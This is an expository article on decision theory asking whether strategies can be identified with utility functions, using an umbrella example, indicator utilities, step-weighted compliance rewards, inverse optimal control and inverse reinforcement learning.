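# Whether strategies can be identified with utility functions

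## Histories, strategies and expected utility

In decision theory, a strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does at every point of a decision problem. A utility function assigns numbers to the ways events can turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Textbooks usually start from a utility function and look for the strategy that does best by it. One can also start from any strategy and ask whether some utility function makes it the best one, and whether the two then carry the same information. If they do, describing what an agent does is equivalent to describing what it wants.

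The tools for this question come from game theory, which treats a decision problem as a game with one player. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theory of utility in 1944, and Harold Kuhn developed much of the theory of sequential play in the early 1950s.

### The umbrella problem

Suppose that it rains or shines, each with probability 1/2. The agent sees which, and then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. A history is a complete record of the chance events and the agent's actions, in the order in which they occurred. This problem has four histories: (rain, take), (rain, leave), (shine, take) and (shine, leave). Here "history" always means a complete record, though game theorists often call incomplete records histories too, and call the complete ones terminal.

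Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define every one-person problem of this kind by a set of possible sequences of moves, a utility for each complete sequence, the places where chance moves, a positive probability for each thing chance can do there, and a division of the agent's own moves into information sets. An information set is a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart and must therefore treat alike. Below, "decision point" means an information set. The umbrella problem has two decision points, "I see rain" and "I see sunshine", and each contains a single situation.

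A pure strategy, also called a "deterministic policy" in writing on sequential decisions, fixes one action at every decision point. The umbrella problem has two decision points with two actions at each, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 pure strategies: always take the umbrella, take it only in rain, take it only in sunshine, or never take it. The textbook chapters *Sequential Games* distinguish two readings of such a rule, as a complete description of how someone behaves given what they have observed, or as the plan that the person has in mind. The readings coincide for anyone who always carries out the plan, and they can be treated as the same until the question is what an outside observer could learn.

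A pure strategy also covers situations that it prevents from arising. Suppose the agent first chooses whether to go out or stay in, and sees the weather only if it goes out. There are now three decision points and eight pure strategies, four of which begin with "stay in". Those four differ only in what the agent would do about the umbrella if it went out, so they all lead to the same history, and no utility function on histories could rank one above another. Strategies that give every history the same probability are outcome-equivalent, and the list of those probabilities is the strategy's outcome distribution. A "unique optimum" will therefore mean a strategy with strictly higher expected utility than every strategy that is not outcome-equivalent to it.

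An agent can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the agent draws once before play begins. For example, it might draw "take the umbrella only in rain" with probability 0.8 and "always take the umbrella" with probability 0.2. A behaviour strategy gives a probability for each action at every decision point, and the agent draws an action each time it reaches one. For example, it might take the umbrella with probability 0.9 on seeing rain and 0.2 on seeing sunshine. In the umbrella problem, a behaviour strategy needs two numbers and a mixed strategy needs three, since there are four pure strategies and their probabilities must add up to 1.

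How closely mixed and behaviour strategies match depends on the agent's memory. An agent has perfect recall if it never forgets what it knew or did earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein define this precisely using the agent's experience, which is the sequence of decision points it has met and actions it has taken so far. Recall is perfect if any two situations in the same information set have the same experience behind them. The umbrella problem satisfies this condition trivially, since the agent acts only once. It would not satisfy it if the agent saw the weather, chose a pair of shoes, and then had to decide about the umbrella after forgetting either the weather or which shoes it had put on. Recall also fails in what Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness, where the agent cannot tell whether it is at a decision point for the first time or the second. When recall is perfect, a theorem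 of Kuhn's guarantees that mixed and behaviour strategies can produce the same outcome distributions.

### The probability of a history

Write σ for a strategy and h for a history. The probability of h then splits into two factors:

P(h | σ) = C(h) × S(h | σ)

The chance part C(h) is the product of the probabilities of all the chance moves in h. The strategy part S(h | σ) depends on the kind of strategy. If σ is pure, S(h | σ) is 1 when σ prescribes every action the agent takes in h, and 0 otherwise. If σ is a behaviour strategy, S(h | σ) is the product of the probabilities that σ gives to the agent's actions in h. If σ is mixed, S(h | σ) is the total weight that σ gives to the pure strategies that agree with h.

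For behaviour strategies, the formula comes from multiplying probabilities along a branch of the tree. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first move, times the probability of its second move given the first, and so on. Each factor is the probability of a move by either chance or the agent, so the product can be split into chance's factors and the agent's. With a mixed strategy, the agent makes a single random draw before play. Chance's moves do not depend on that draw, so the probability of a sequence is still the product of a chance part and an agent part.

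The table shows this calculation for the pure strategy "take it only in rain" and for the behaviour strategy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Its last column gives a utility function for someone who dislikes getting wet and, to a lesser extent, carrying things.

| History | Chance part | Strategy part, "only in rain" | Strategy part, 0.9 and 0.2 | Probability under 0.9 and 0.2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
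| rain, take | 1/2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 6 |
| rain, leave | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| shine, take | 1/2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 7 |
| shine, leave | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 10 |

The chance part is the same whatever the agent does, so the two rainy histories have a total probability of 1/2 under every strategy, and so do the two sunny ones. The agent can move probability between taking and leaving within each kind of weather, but not from rain to sunshine.

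### Expected utility

The expected utility of a strategy is the average of the utilities of the histories, each weighted by its probability:

EU(σ, u) = Σ P(h | σ) × u(h), summed over all histories h

With the utilities in the table, "take it only in rain" has an expected utility of ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8. The expected utility is 6.5 for "always take it", 5 for "never take it", and 3.5 for "take it only in sunshine". For the behaviour strategy, it is 0.45 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.10 × 7 + 0.40 × 10 = 7.4. For the mixed strategy that assigns probability 0.8 to "only in rain" and 0.2 to "always", it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 7.7. Calculating this from the four histories gives the same result but takes longer.

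Why average, and where would numbers like 6 and 7 come from? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered both questions by starting from preferences. The objects of preference in their theorem are lotteries, that is, probability distributions over a fixed set of outcomes. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
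- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

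Continuity also gives us a way to measure utilities. We can set the utility of the worst umbrella history, (rain, leave), at 0 and that of the best, (shine, leave), at 1, then find the gamble between these two that the agent considers exactly as good as (rain, take) for certain. If that gamble gives the best history a probability of 0.6, the utility of (rain, take) is 0.6. Multiplying all the utilities by ten gives the 6 in the table. This doesn't change the order of the strategies. Because the probabilities of the histories add up to 1, replacing u by a × u + b, with a > 0, turns each strategy's expected utility E into a × E + b.

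The theorem assumes a ranking of all lotteries on the outcomes, including many that the decision problem cannot offer. For example, no strategy in the umbrella problem yields "(rain, take) for certain", because none makes rain certain. The theorem also assumes independence, which is contentious. The best-known challenge to it is a pair of choices between gambles, devised by Maurice Allais in 1953, in which many people violate the axiom and see nothing wrong with having done so.

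A strategy provides much less evidence than a ranking of lotteries because it records only what the agent does in one problem, so the theorem's uniqueness result does not automatically apply to it. Looking at behaviour in more problems can narrow the gap. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) asks when an agent's preferences between consequences can explain its behaviour in every finite decision tree as the avoidance of foreseeable mistakes. He derives completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed them as axioms. But his result relies on an unrestricted range of trees, so we have to work out separately how well a utility function can account for a strategy in a single tree.

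### Whole histories as outcomes

The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. One option is to assign utility only to final states. *A simple toy coherence theorem* does this and studies which policies are optimal for some such assignment. The other option, used here unless otherwise stated, is to treat each whole history as an outcome.

The choice matters even in the umbrella example. A decision table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a walk with an umbrella the same outcome in either weather, "comfortable stroll". There are then three outcomes instead of four, and (rain, take) and (shine, take) must have equal utility, whereas they have utilities 6 and 7 in the table above. *Sequential Games* gives the general relation. The rules of a game include a function g from histories to consequences, a player has a utility function v on consequences, and the utility of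 a history h is v(g(h)). Every utility function on consequences therefore yields one on histories. But a utility function on histories may not come from one on consequences if g maps two histories to the same consequence, because it can give those histories different utilities.

People seem to care about how an outcome is reached as well as the outcome itself. A comment on *Utility versus Reward function* imagines a world that can be turned into a better one only by killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. Someone may think the second world better and still think the move terrible. A utility function on histories can represent that judgement, which a utility function on final states cannot. The post itself also gives some support for assigning a single number to each complete history. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, any agent that collects rewards along the way,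 each of which may depend on everything so far, chooses the same policies as some agent with one utility at the end, and vice versa. If there is no last step, the match is only partial.

Even a complete history can omit something the player cares about. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) imagines that you have decided to walk out of a quarrel with a friend, Barbara. You might slam the door if you think she would have shouted had you stayed, and close it quietly if you think she wouldn't have. What she would have done is not part of the history, because you left before she could respond. Game theory usually equates consequences with histories and so ignores such concerns. Following earlier work by Hammond, Perea lets consequences include anything the player cares about, such as unrealised actions.

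Defining utility over whole histories allows a great many utility functions, some of them odd. One is the indicator utility function of a strategy, which assigns 1 to every history in which the agent followed that strategy throughout and 0 to all others. It is debatable whether such a function should count as a goal, but the definition of expected utility does not exclude it.

### What "identified with" can mean

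The claim that strategies can be identified with utility functions can mean at least three things, and an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

*Representation* is the claim that every strategy is the unique optimum of some utility function. The utility function may depend on the strategy. The optimum must be unique because a utility function that assigns 5 to every history makes every strategy optimal, and so doesn't single out any of them.

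*Uniqueness* is the claim that each strategy has only one such utility function, apart from changes of scale and zero point. If representation and uniqueness both held, one could translate strategies into utility functions and back.

*Separation* is the claim that strategies differ exactly when their expected-utility profiles differ. A strategy's profile consists of its expected utility under each possible utility function, so the claim doesn't use the idea of a best strategy. For example, the profile of "take it only in rain" has the entry 8 for the utility function in the table, and 1/2 for the function that gives 1 to taking the umbrella and 0 to leaving it. Strategies with different profiles must be different, because each strategy has only one profile. The converse, that different strategies always have different profiles, needs an argument, and it depends on whether "different" refers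 to the rules themselves or to the outcome distributions they produce.

A related result concerns what an agent could do rather than what it does. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, a post of August 2026, considers the set of distributions over courses of events that an agent can bring about, and lists the highest expected utility the agent could reach under each utility function. The set can be recovered from this list if the agent can also choose among its options at random and the set contains its limit points. The list therefore identifies what the agent can do, but not which of the available strategies it follows.

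Most of the cases in the later sections test representation. The umbrella problem with a fixed plan tests it for pure strategies, a 70/30 random choice for strategies that randomise, and the absent-minded driver for an agent without perfect recall. Another case still requires a unique optimum but replaces expected utility with other objectives. A fifth keeps expected utility but allows only utility functions built from step-by-step rewards or from final states. The observer's problem, in which someone sees a plan and tries to infer the utility function, tests uniqueness. Another case tests separation by comparing random strategies across all utility functions at once. The twitching robot raises a different doubt about representation, which is whether we learn anything about a machine by finding a utility function that fits its behaviour.

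## A fixed plan made uniquely best: the umbrella problem

Every pure strategy is the unique optimum of some utility function over histories. This is the claim of representation, restricted to agents that do not randomise. The proof takes a few lines and needs only the indicator utility function. Finding a function that also ranks what the agent does after departing from its plan takes more care, and one well-known version of the argument fails when the agent can affect how long its history lasts.

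### Four plans and their random variants

Take the plan "umbrella in rain, none in sunshine". Its indicator utility function gives 1 to (rain, take) and (shine, leave), and 0 to (rain, leave) and (shine, take). An agent that follows the plan ends up in one of the first two histories whatever the weather, so it earns 1 for certain. The other three pure strategies earn less:

| Pure strategy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it shines | Expected utility |
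|---|---|---|---|
| take it only in rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always take it | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| never take it | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| take it only in sunshine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomising does not help. Suppose the agent takes the umbrella with probability r when it sees rain and with probability s when it sees sunshine. Its expected utility is ½r + ½(1 − s), which reaches 1 only if r = 1 and s = 0. The behaviour strategy with r = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The missing 0.15 is the total probability that the agent departs from the plan, made up of 0.05 for rain without the umbrella and 0.10 for sunshine with it.

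The loss also equals the probability of departing when an agent draws a whole plan before play begins. If it draws "only in rain" with probability 0.8 and "always" with probability 0.2, it earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9, a loss of 0.1. It draws the wrong plan one time in five, but the two plans differ only in sunshine, so it departs only one time in ten.

### The proof for any pure strategy

Let π be a pure strategy in a finite decision problem, and let H(π) be the set of histories in which the agent followed π throughout. The indicator utility function u gives 1 to these histories only. With C(h) for the chance part of a history's probability and S(h | σ) for the strategy part, as before, any strategy σ, random or not, earns

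EU(σ, u) = Σ C(h) × S(h | σ), summed over the histories h in H(π)

For π itself, the strategy part is 1 throughout H(π) and 0 elsewhere. The probabilities of all histories under π add up to 1, so the chance parts C(h) of the histories in H(π) also add up to 1, and π earns exactly 1.

For any other strategy σ, each S(h | σ) is at most 1, so σ earns at most 1. If σ earns exactly 1, then S(h | σ) must equal 1 for every history in H(π), because every C(h) is positive and a single smaller value would make the sum less than 1. In that case σ gives each history in H(π) the same probability as π does and every other history probability 0, so the two strategies are outcome-equivalent. Any strategy that is not outcome-equivalent to π therefore earns strictly less than π, so π is the unique optimum up to outcome-equivalence.

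The sum in the formula is the probability that an agent using σ ends up in H(π), that is, that it never departs from π. So in any finite problem, 1 − EU(σ, u) is the probability that the agent departs from π at least once. The argument does not depend on what the agent remembers, so it also applies to problems with imperfect recall.

### When the chance probabilities change

The definition of the indicator function does not depend on the probabilities of chance's moves. If rain has probability p instead of 1/2, the loss in the umbrella problem becomes p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, both kinds of weather can occur, so any chance of departing from the plan makes the loss positive. The same function therefore makes the same plan uniquely best for every such p.

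Utility functions do not generally have this property. Suppose the agent must decide whether to take the umbrella before it sees the weather. As before, its utilities in rain are 6 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it, and in sunshine they are 7 and 10. Taking it then has expected utility 7 − p and leaving it has 10 − 10p, so taking it is better only if p is greater than 1/3. Under the indicator function of "take it", taking it is better for every p, so an agent with that utility function would carry out the plan even if its forecast were badly wrong.

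The probabilities do affect how much a departure from the plan lowers expected utility. If it rains one day in a hundred, leaving the umbrella at home whenever it rains lowers expected utility by only 0.01. If it never rains, "take it only in rain" ties with "never take it". The plan is then no longer the only best rule, but it is still a unique optimum in the sense used here, because the two rules are outcome-equivalent. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude this case by requiring every chance move to have positive probability.

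### Scoring each step separately

The umbrella problem has one action per history. For histories with several actions, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed scoring each action separately. At each step, the agent receives 1 if it takes the action that the plan prescribes given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The utility of a history is the sum of these scores. The plan scores 1 at every step, and Shah concluded that any other policy must score lower.

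This is correct if every history has the same number of steps. With N steps, the plan gets a utility of N, and each departure lowers the total by 1. But the conclusion can be false when the agent's actions determine when a history ends, as David Krueger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a reply to Shah. An agent might depart from the plan to collect more utility later, for example by avoiding a state that ends the history.

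A problem with five histories is enough to show the failure. The agent first chooses between "stop", which ends the history, and "go on". If it goes on, it chooses between left and right twice, and then the history ends. The plan is to stop, but to go left both times if the agent has somehow gone on. The agent earns 1 for each step that complies with the plan and 0 for each step that doesn't. Stopping therefore earns 1, while going on and then going left twice earns 2. The best strategy under this function is to go on, even though the function was supposed to make stopping best.

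This is because the number of compliant steps in a history is the total number of steps minus the number of departures. If all histories are equally long, maximising compliant steps is the same as minimising departures. If they are not, a longer history can have more compliant steps despite having more departures. In the example, going on adds two steps but only one departure, so the number of compliant steps rises by one.

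Krueger corrects this by giving the agent 0 at every step from its first departure onward, even if it returns to the plan. The utility of a history is then the number of steps before the first departure. Going on therefore earns 0 whatever the agent does afterwards, and stopping earns 1.

The correction works in every finite problem. If we hold fixed how each of chance's moves would turn out, the plan and a rival strategy produce the same events until the rival first departs from the plan. At that step the plan earns 1, and the rival earns 0 then and at every later step. The plan is therefore ahead by at least 1 whenever the rival departs, so its expected utility is higher by at least the probability of a departure. The indicator function also avoids the problem, because it gives one score to the whole history and the agent cannot raise that score by lasting longer.

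### Conduct after a departure

Under both repairs, the indicator function and Krueger's version, an agent that has gone on will earn 0 whether it then goes left or right. The plan is to go left, but neither utility function ranks left above right.

This does not matter for a unique optimum as defined here, because an agent that follows the plan never reaches those choices. But the plan covers them too, and one might want the utility function to account for them, because the agent might slip or someone might start it in the middle of the problem. Game theory has a related standard called subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. It requires a strategy to be best from each point at which the rest of the game can be treated as a separate game, including points that the strategy avoids.

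Expected utility calculated from the start of play cannot make a plan strictly better than an outcome-equivalent one, since the two always tie. The stronger requirement is that, from every decision point onwards, following the plan should have strictly higher expected utility than any course of action that might depart from it.

One way to meet the requirement is to keep Shah's scores but give earlier steps more weight. Number the agent's steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let the score for complying at step t be w(t). The agent will never gain by departing at step t if w(t) is greater than everything it could collect afterwards:

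w(t) > w(t+1) + w(t+2) + w(t+3) + …

One choice is w(t) = εᵗ, with ε between 0 and 1. The sum on the right is then a geometric series equal to εᵗ⁺¹/(1 − ε). This is less than εᵗ exactly when ε/(1 − ε) < 1, that is, when ε < 1/2. With such an ε, one lapse outweighs all later compliance, however long the history lasts.

So the step-weighted utility of a history is the sum of εᵗ over the steps at which the agent followed the plan. At any decision point at step t, the agent earns εᵗ now and at least 0 later if it complies, but 0 now and less than εᵗ later if it departs. The worst outcome after complying is therefore better than the best outcome after departing. This holds even at decision points that only an earlier mistake could lead to, because what the agent has already earned adds the same amount to every continuation.

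With ε = 1/3, the scores for steps 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1/3 and 1/9. Stopping earns 1, and going on earns at most 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. The table compares this function with the others, and its last column gives minus the number of departures.

| History | Shah's sum | Indicator | Krueger's version | Step-weighted, ε = 1/3 | Minus the number of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
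| go on, left, left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 | −1 |
| go on, left, right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −2 |
| go on, right, left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | −2 |
| go on, right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn to collect rewards over time, the counterpart of ε is called the discount factor. It is usually close to 1, which would not work here. With a factor of 0.9, going on and then going left twice earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, more than the 1 for stopping. Any ε below about 0.618 would work in this problem, because at most two steps can follow a departure and ε + ε² is then less than 1. The bound of 1/2 works for histories of every length.

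The last column of the table suggests a simpler solution. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which Krueger co-wrote, proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function. The proof assigns a reward of 0 to any action the policy might take and −1 to any other. It concerns Markov decision processes, where the current state determines what the agent can do and how likely each next state is, but we can assign the same rewards when the prescribed action depends on the whole history so far. Under these rewards, a deterministic policy is the only optimal one, apart from differences in states that are never reached.

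Penalties remove the advantage of longer paths, because a compliant step adds nothing. Stopping earns 0, and going on earns −1 at best. Penalties also cover what the agent does after a departure, without any weighting. An agent that has gone on can't recover the lost point, but it loses another each time it moves right. In a finite problem, the expected utility of a strategy is minus the expected number of departures.

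So there are simpler ways to cover every decision point than the step-weighted function. But that function shows what it takes to do this with positive scores, and it treats late lapses very differently. With ε = 1/3, a lapse at step 10 lowers utility by at most 1/59,049, the score for that step, whereas minus the number of departures falls by 1 for a lapse at any step. Both functions make the same plan best, as do many others, which makes it difficult for an observer to infer the utility function from the plan.

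### Histories that never end

Now suppose the agent sees the weather and decides about the umbrella every day forever, so that histories are no longer finite. If rain and sunshine both remain possible every day, each complete history has probability 0, just as any single infinite sequence of coin tosses does. We therefore can't compute expected utility by summing over single histories, and must use the probabilities of sets of histories instead. With that change, the proof for the indicator function still holds. A strategy's expected utility is the probability that the agent never departs from the plan, and it equals 1 only if the strategy gives every finite stretch of events the same probability as the plan does.

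The function becomes very coarse, however. Suppose an agent follows the plan but makes a mistake with probability 0.01 each day, independently of other days. The probability that it has made no mistake is about 0.37 after 100 days and about 0.00004 after 1,000 days, and it approaches 0 over time. The agent's expected utility is therefore 0, the same as for an agent that never follows the plan. Under the step-weighted function with ε = 1/3, perfect compliance has utility 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, and the agent with occasional mistakes has expected utility 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485.

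In reply to Krueger, Shah explained that the sum assumed an infinite horizon with no terminal states. This removes the incentive to prolong the history, since all histories are equally long. But an unweighted sum of 1s is then infinite whether the agent always follows the plan, departs from it once, or departs every second day, so it doesn't make the plan uniquely best. Discounting solves this. If step t has weight γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, following the plan gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), and a departure at step t reduces that total by γᵗ.

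Discounting alone is not enough when some histories end and others don't. Suppose the agent can stop at once or go on for ever, and γ is 0.9. Stopping earns 1, while going on and complying from then on earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The bound of 1/2 is needed again, and here it is exact. With ε = 1/3, going on for ever earns at most 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1/2, which is less than stopping earns. With ε = 1/2, it would earn 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, the same as stopping.

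Penalties need a discount factor too, or an agent that keeps making mistakes would have an expected utility of minus infinity. Any factor between 0 and 1 will do, because an agent can never gain anything after departing from the plan. The 2022 proof includes such a factor in its problem description and puts no further condition on it.

### Earlier statements of the construction

Long before these exchanges, control engineers noticed that one can always find an objective to fit the behaviour. They were trying to work backwards from a control system to the loss function it minimises, which is called the inverse optimal control problem. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, hoped to find out what human operators optimise when they steer a machine by hand. They noted that any control system is optimal under some loss function, even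 an unstable system, whose motions grow until they become disastrous.

Obermayer and Muckler regarded such cases as trivial and excluded them. Following Rudolf Kalman, they considered only linear systems with quadratic loss functions, and set conditions on what the controller can observe and influence. Under these restrictions, only some control laws are optimal. An optimal law must be stable, for example. Every control system can therefore be represented as minimizing a loss function only if the choice of loss function is unrestricted.

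The 1965 report gave no general recipe for the loss function, but *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control* (Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre, 2014) gives one for motion in continuous time. The cost is the square of any continuous function of the state and the control that is zero all along the observed behaviour. The observed behaviour is then optimal, because its total cost is zero and no behaviour can have a negative cost. If the behaviour follows a continuous rule that sets the control for each state, one such function is the difference between the actual control and the one the rule prescribes. Squaring it gives a continuous counterpart of the penalty for departures. A departure that lasts only an instant adds no cost, because the total cost is an integral over time. Pauwels and colleagues accept these solutions as valid but call them "mathematical artifacts", since no real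 optimising process need have produced the behaviour. Whether representing a strategy by its indicator function is empty in the same way is a separate question, which comes up with the twitching robot.

Daniel Dewey applied the whole-history version to artificial agents in 2011. He asked whether agents that maximise the expected value of a utility function over their histories of actions and observations have any characteristic behaviour. They have none, because any agent maximises the indicator utility function of its own strategy. The stopping problem does not affect this version.

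Shah acknowledged that the idea was not new and referred to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposes using a user's feedback to train a model of what the user wants, and then training an agent on rewards from that model. To justify the hope that a suitable reward function exists, it defines H as the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and considers a reward function that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the agent's history belongs to H. An agent that maximises this reward is supposed to stay in H with probability 1. Krueger's correction to Shah rests on this definition, which makes the reward depend on the whole history so far, not just the latest action.

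The 2018 paper's claim differs from the one proved above. H may contain the histories of many strategies, so the reward function need not single out any of them. For the optimum to be unique, H has to be the set of histories in which the agent has followed one particular plan. The paper also states the result for any nonempty H, but this condition is too weak when chance plays a part. In the umbrella problem, if H contains only (shine, leave), no strategy can stay in H with probability 1, because it rains half the time. The argument needs a strategy that keeps the agent in H however the chance events turn out, and one always exists when H is the set of histories of a single plan. Leike and colleagues present the argument only as an existence proof and leave open whether a model could represent such a reward function or learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback.

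AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) restates the idea for observed behaviour, referring to Shah. Any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. This is true, but a strategy also specifies what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. Suppose we see the agent take its umbrella on a rainy day, and we assign 1 to (rain, take) and 0 to the other three histories. "Take it only in rain" and "always take it" then both earn 1/2. To make the first strategy uniquely best, a utility function must also rank leaving the umbrella on a sunny day above taking it, and we have not seen what the agent does on sunny days.

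## One plan, many utility functions: the observer's problem

Suppose an observer wants to find an agent's utility function, and knows that the agent maximises expected utility and that the agent's whole plan in the umbrella problem is "take it only in rain". The indicator function would explain the plan, and so would the utilities of someone who dislikes getting wet and carrying things. Infinitely many other functions would also explain it, and these functions can lead to different choices when the problem changes.

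### Two inequalities

Write a and b for the utilities of taking and leaving the umbrella in rain, and c and d for taking and leaving it in sunshine. Compare the plan with a strategy that takes the umbrella with probability r in rain and s in sunshine. The plan's lead in expected utility is

½(1 − r)(a − b) + ½s(d − c)

The plan is uniquely best exactly when a > b and d > c. If both inequalities hold, any departure from r = 1 and s = 0 makes the agent worse off. If a is not greater than b, the agent loses nothing by leaving the umbrella at home in rain, and if d is not greater than c, the agent loses nothing by carrying it in sunshine.

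The four numbers only have to satisfy these two inequalities. Neither compares a rainy history with a sunny one, because the agent doesn't choose the weather. The table gives three functions that satisfy both, the third of which belongs to someone who loves rain.

| Utility function | a (rain, take) | b (rain, leave) | c (shine, take) | d (shine, leave) | Takes it in advance if the chance of rain exceeds |
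|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes getting wet and carrying things | 6 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 1/3 |
| Indicator function of the plan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Loves rain | 100 | 99 | 0 | 9 | 9/10 |

The last column shows the variant in which the agent decides before seeing the weather. If rain has probability p, taking the umbrella is better when p(a − b) > (1 − p)(d − c). At a 40% chance of rain, an agent with the first function takes the umbrella and agents with the other two leave it. An observer who has watched the agent only in the original problem can't predict whether it will take the umbrella.

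### A space divided into cones

A utility function on four histories is a point in four-dimensional space. The functions that make the plan uniquely best form an open convex cone. The set is a cone because multiplying all four utilities by a positive number preserves both inequalities. It is convex because any weighted average of two such functions also satisfies them, and open because the inequalities are strict and so still hold after a small enough change to the utilities.

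Reversing one or both inequalities gives the cones of the other three plans. "Always take it" requires a > b and c > d, "never take it" requires b > a and d > c, and "take it only in sunshine" requires b > a and c > d. Only functions with a = b or c = d belong to no cone, and these have zero volume in four dimensions, so the four cones together contain almost all utility functions. The constant functions lie on the boundary of every cone.

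In any finite problem with perfect recall, the utility functions under which a given pure strategy π has higher expected utility than every rival that is not outcome-equivalent to it again form an open convex cone. Expected utility is linear in the utilities of the histories, so each of these finitely many rivals contributes one strict linear inequality. The cone is never empty, because it contains the indicator function of π.

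Suppose we draw a utility function for the umbrella problem at random. Each of the four cones has probability 1/4 if ties have probability zero and the distribution stays the same when we swap "take" and "leave" in the rainy histories alone or in the sunny histories alone. Four independent draws from one continuous distribution meet these conditions. Swapping the rainy labels turns a > b into b > a and leaves the other inequality unchanged, so it maps each cone onto a neighbouring cone with the same probability. Swapping the sunny labels does the same for the other pairs of neighbours, so all four cones are equally likely.

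The equal shares depend on the structure of the problem. In the earlier problem, where the agent either stops or goes on to make two more choices, there are five histories and chance plays no part. If the five utilities are drawn independently, stopping has the highest utility one time in five, so going on is best with probability 4/5. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves more generally that, in a range of Markov decision processes, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open.

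The map from utility functions to optimal plans is therefore many-to-one. Each pure strategy is uniquely best for a cone of utility functions that differ in more than scale and zero point. Recovering a utility function from a plan requires a rule for picking one member of the cone, and that rule has to come from somewhere other than the plan.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call the observer's task inverse reinforcement learning. They usually work with Markov decision processes and infer a reward for each step rather than a utility for each history. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They also pointed out that this set always includes the constant reward, which fits whatever the agent does.

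Requiring a unique optimum rules out the constant reward but leaves the rest of the cone. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. In the umbrella problem, if utilities must lie between 0 and 1, the gaps a − b and d − c are largest when a = d = 1 and b = c = 0. This utility function is the indicator function of the plan.

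Another rule is to take an average. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, want to carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments, where the rewards that fit the expert may recommend different policies. They describe three kinds of existing method:

- Some methods pick any reward that fits and hope that it is the right one.
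- Others guard against the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious.
- Others minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit, using some prior distribution over rewards.

The usual prior for averaging treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this generally makes some deterministic policies more likely to be optimal than others. They replace it with priors that favour no policy, and show that planning with the average reward in a bounded part of the fitting set gives the policy they want.

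In the umbrella problem, a uniform prior already gives each plan an equal share. Averaging all the functions in the cone with utilities between 0 and 1 gives a = d = 2/3 and b = c = 1/3, which is the indicator function with a different scale and zero point. Both rules put the switching point for the advance decision at a 50% chance of rain because they treat rain and sunshine alike, which is an assumption and not something observed about the agent. An agent with the first function in the table switches at one third, so both rules would mispredict its choice when the chance of rain is 40%.

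### Reward changes that never alter the optimum

Part of the ambiguity comes from splitting one total into rewards for separate steps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied what one can add to a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. With discount factor γ, add

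γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. This is potential shaping. Over a whole history, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once, at the next step, with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided that the potential is 0 wherever the history ends.

Suppose a walker can go from the hall to the garden directly or through the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. Give the hall a potential of 10, the kitchen 20 and the garden, where the walk ends, 0. Shaping adds 0 − 10 = −10 to the total reward for the direct route. For the longer route, it adds 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 at the first step and 0.9 × (0 − 20) = −18 at the second, which also makes −10. Shaping changes the rewards along the way but gives neither route an advantage.

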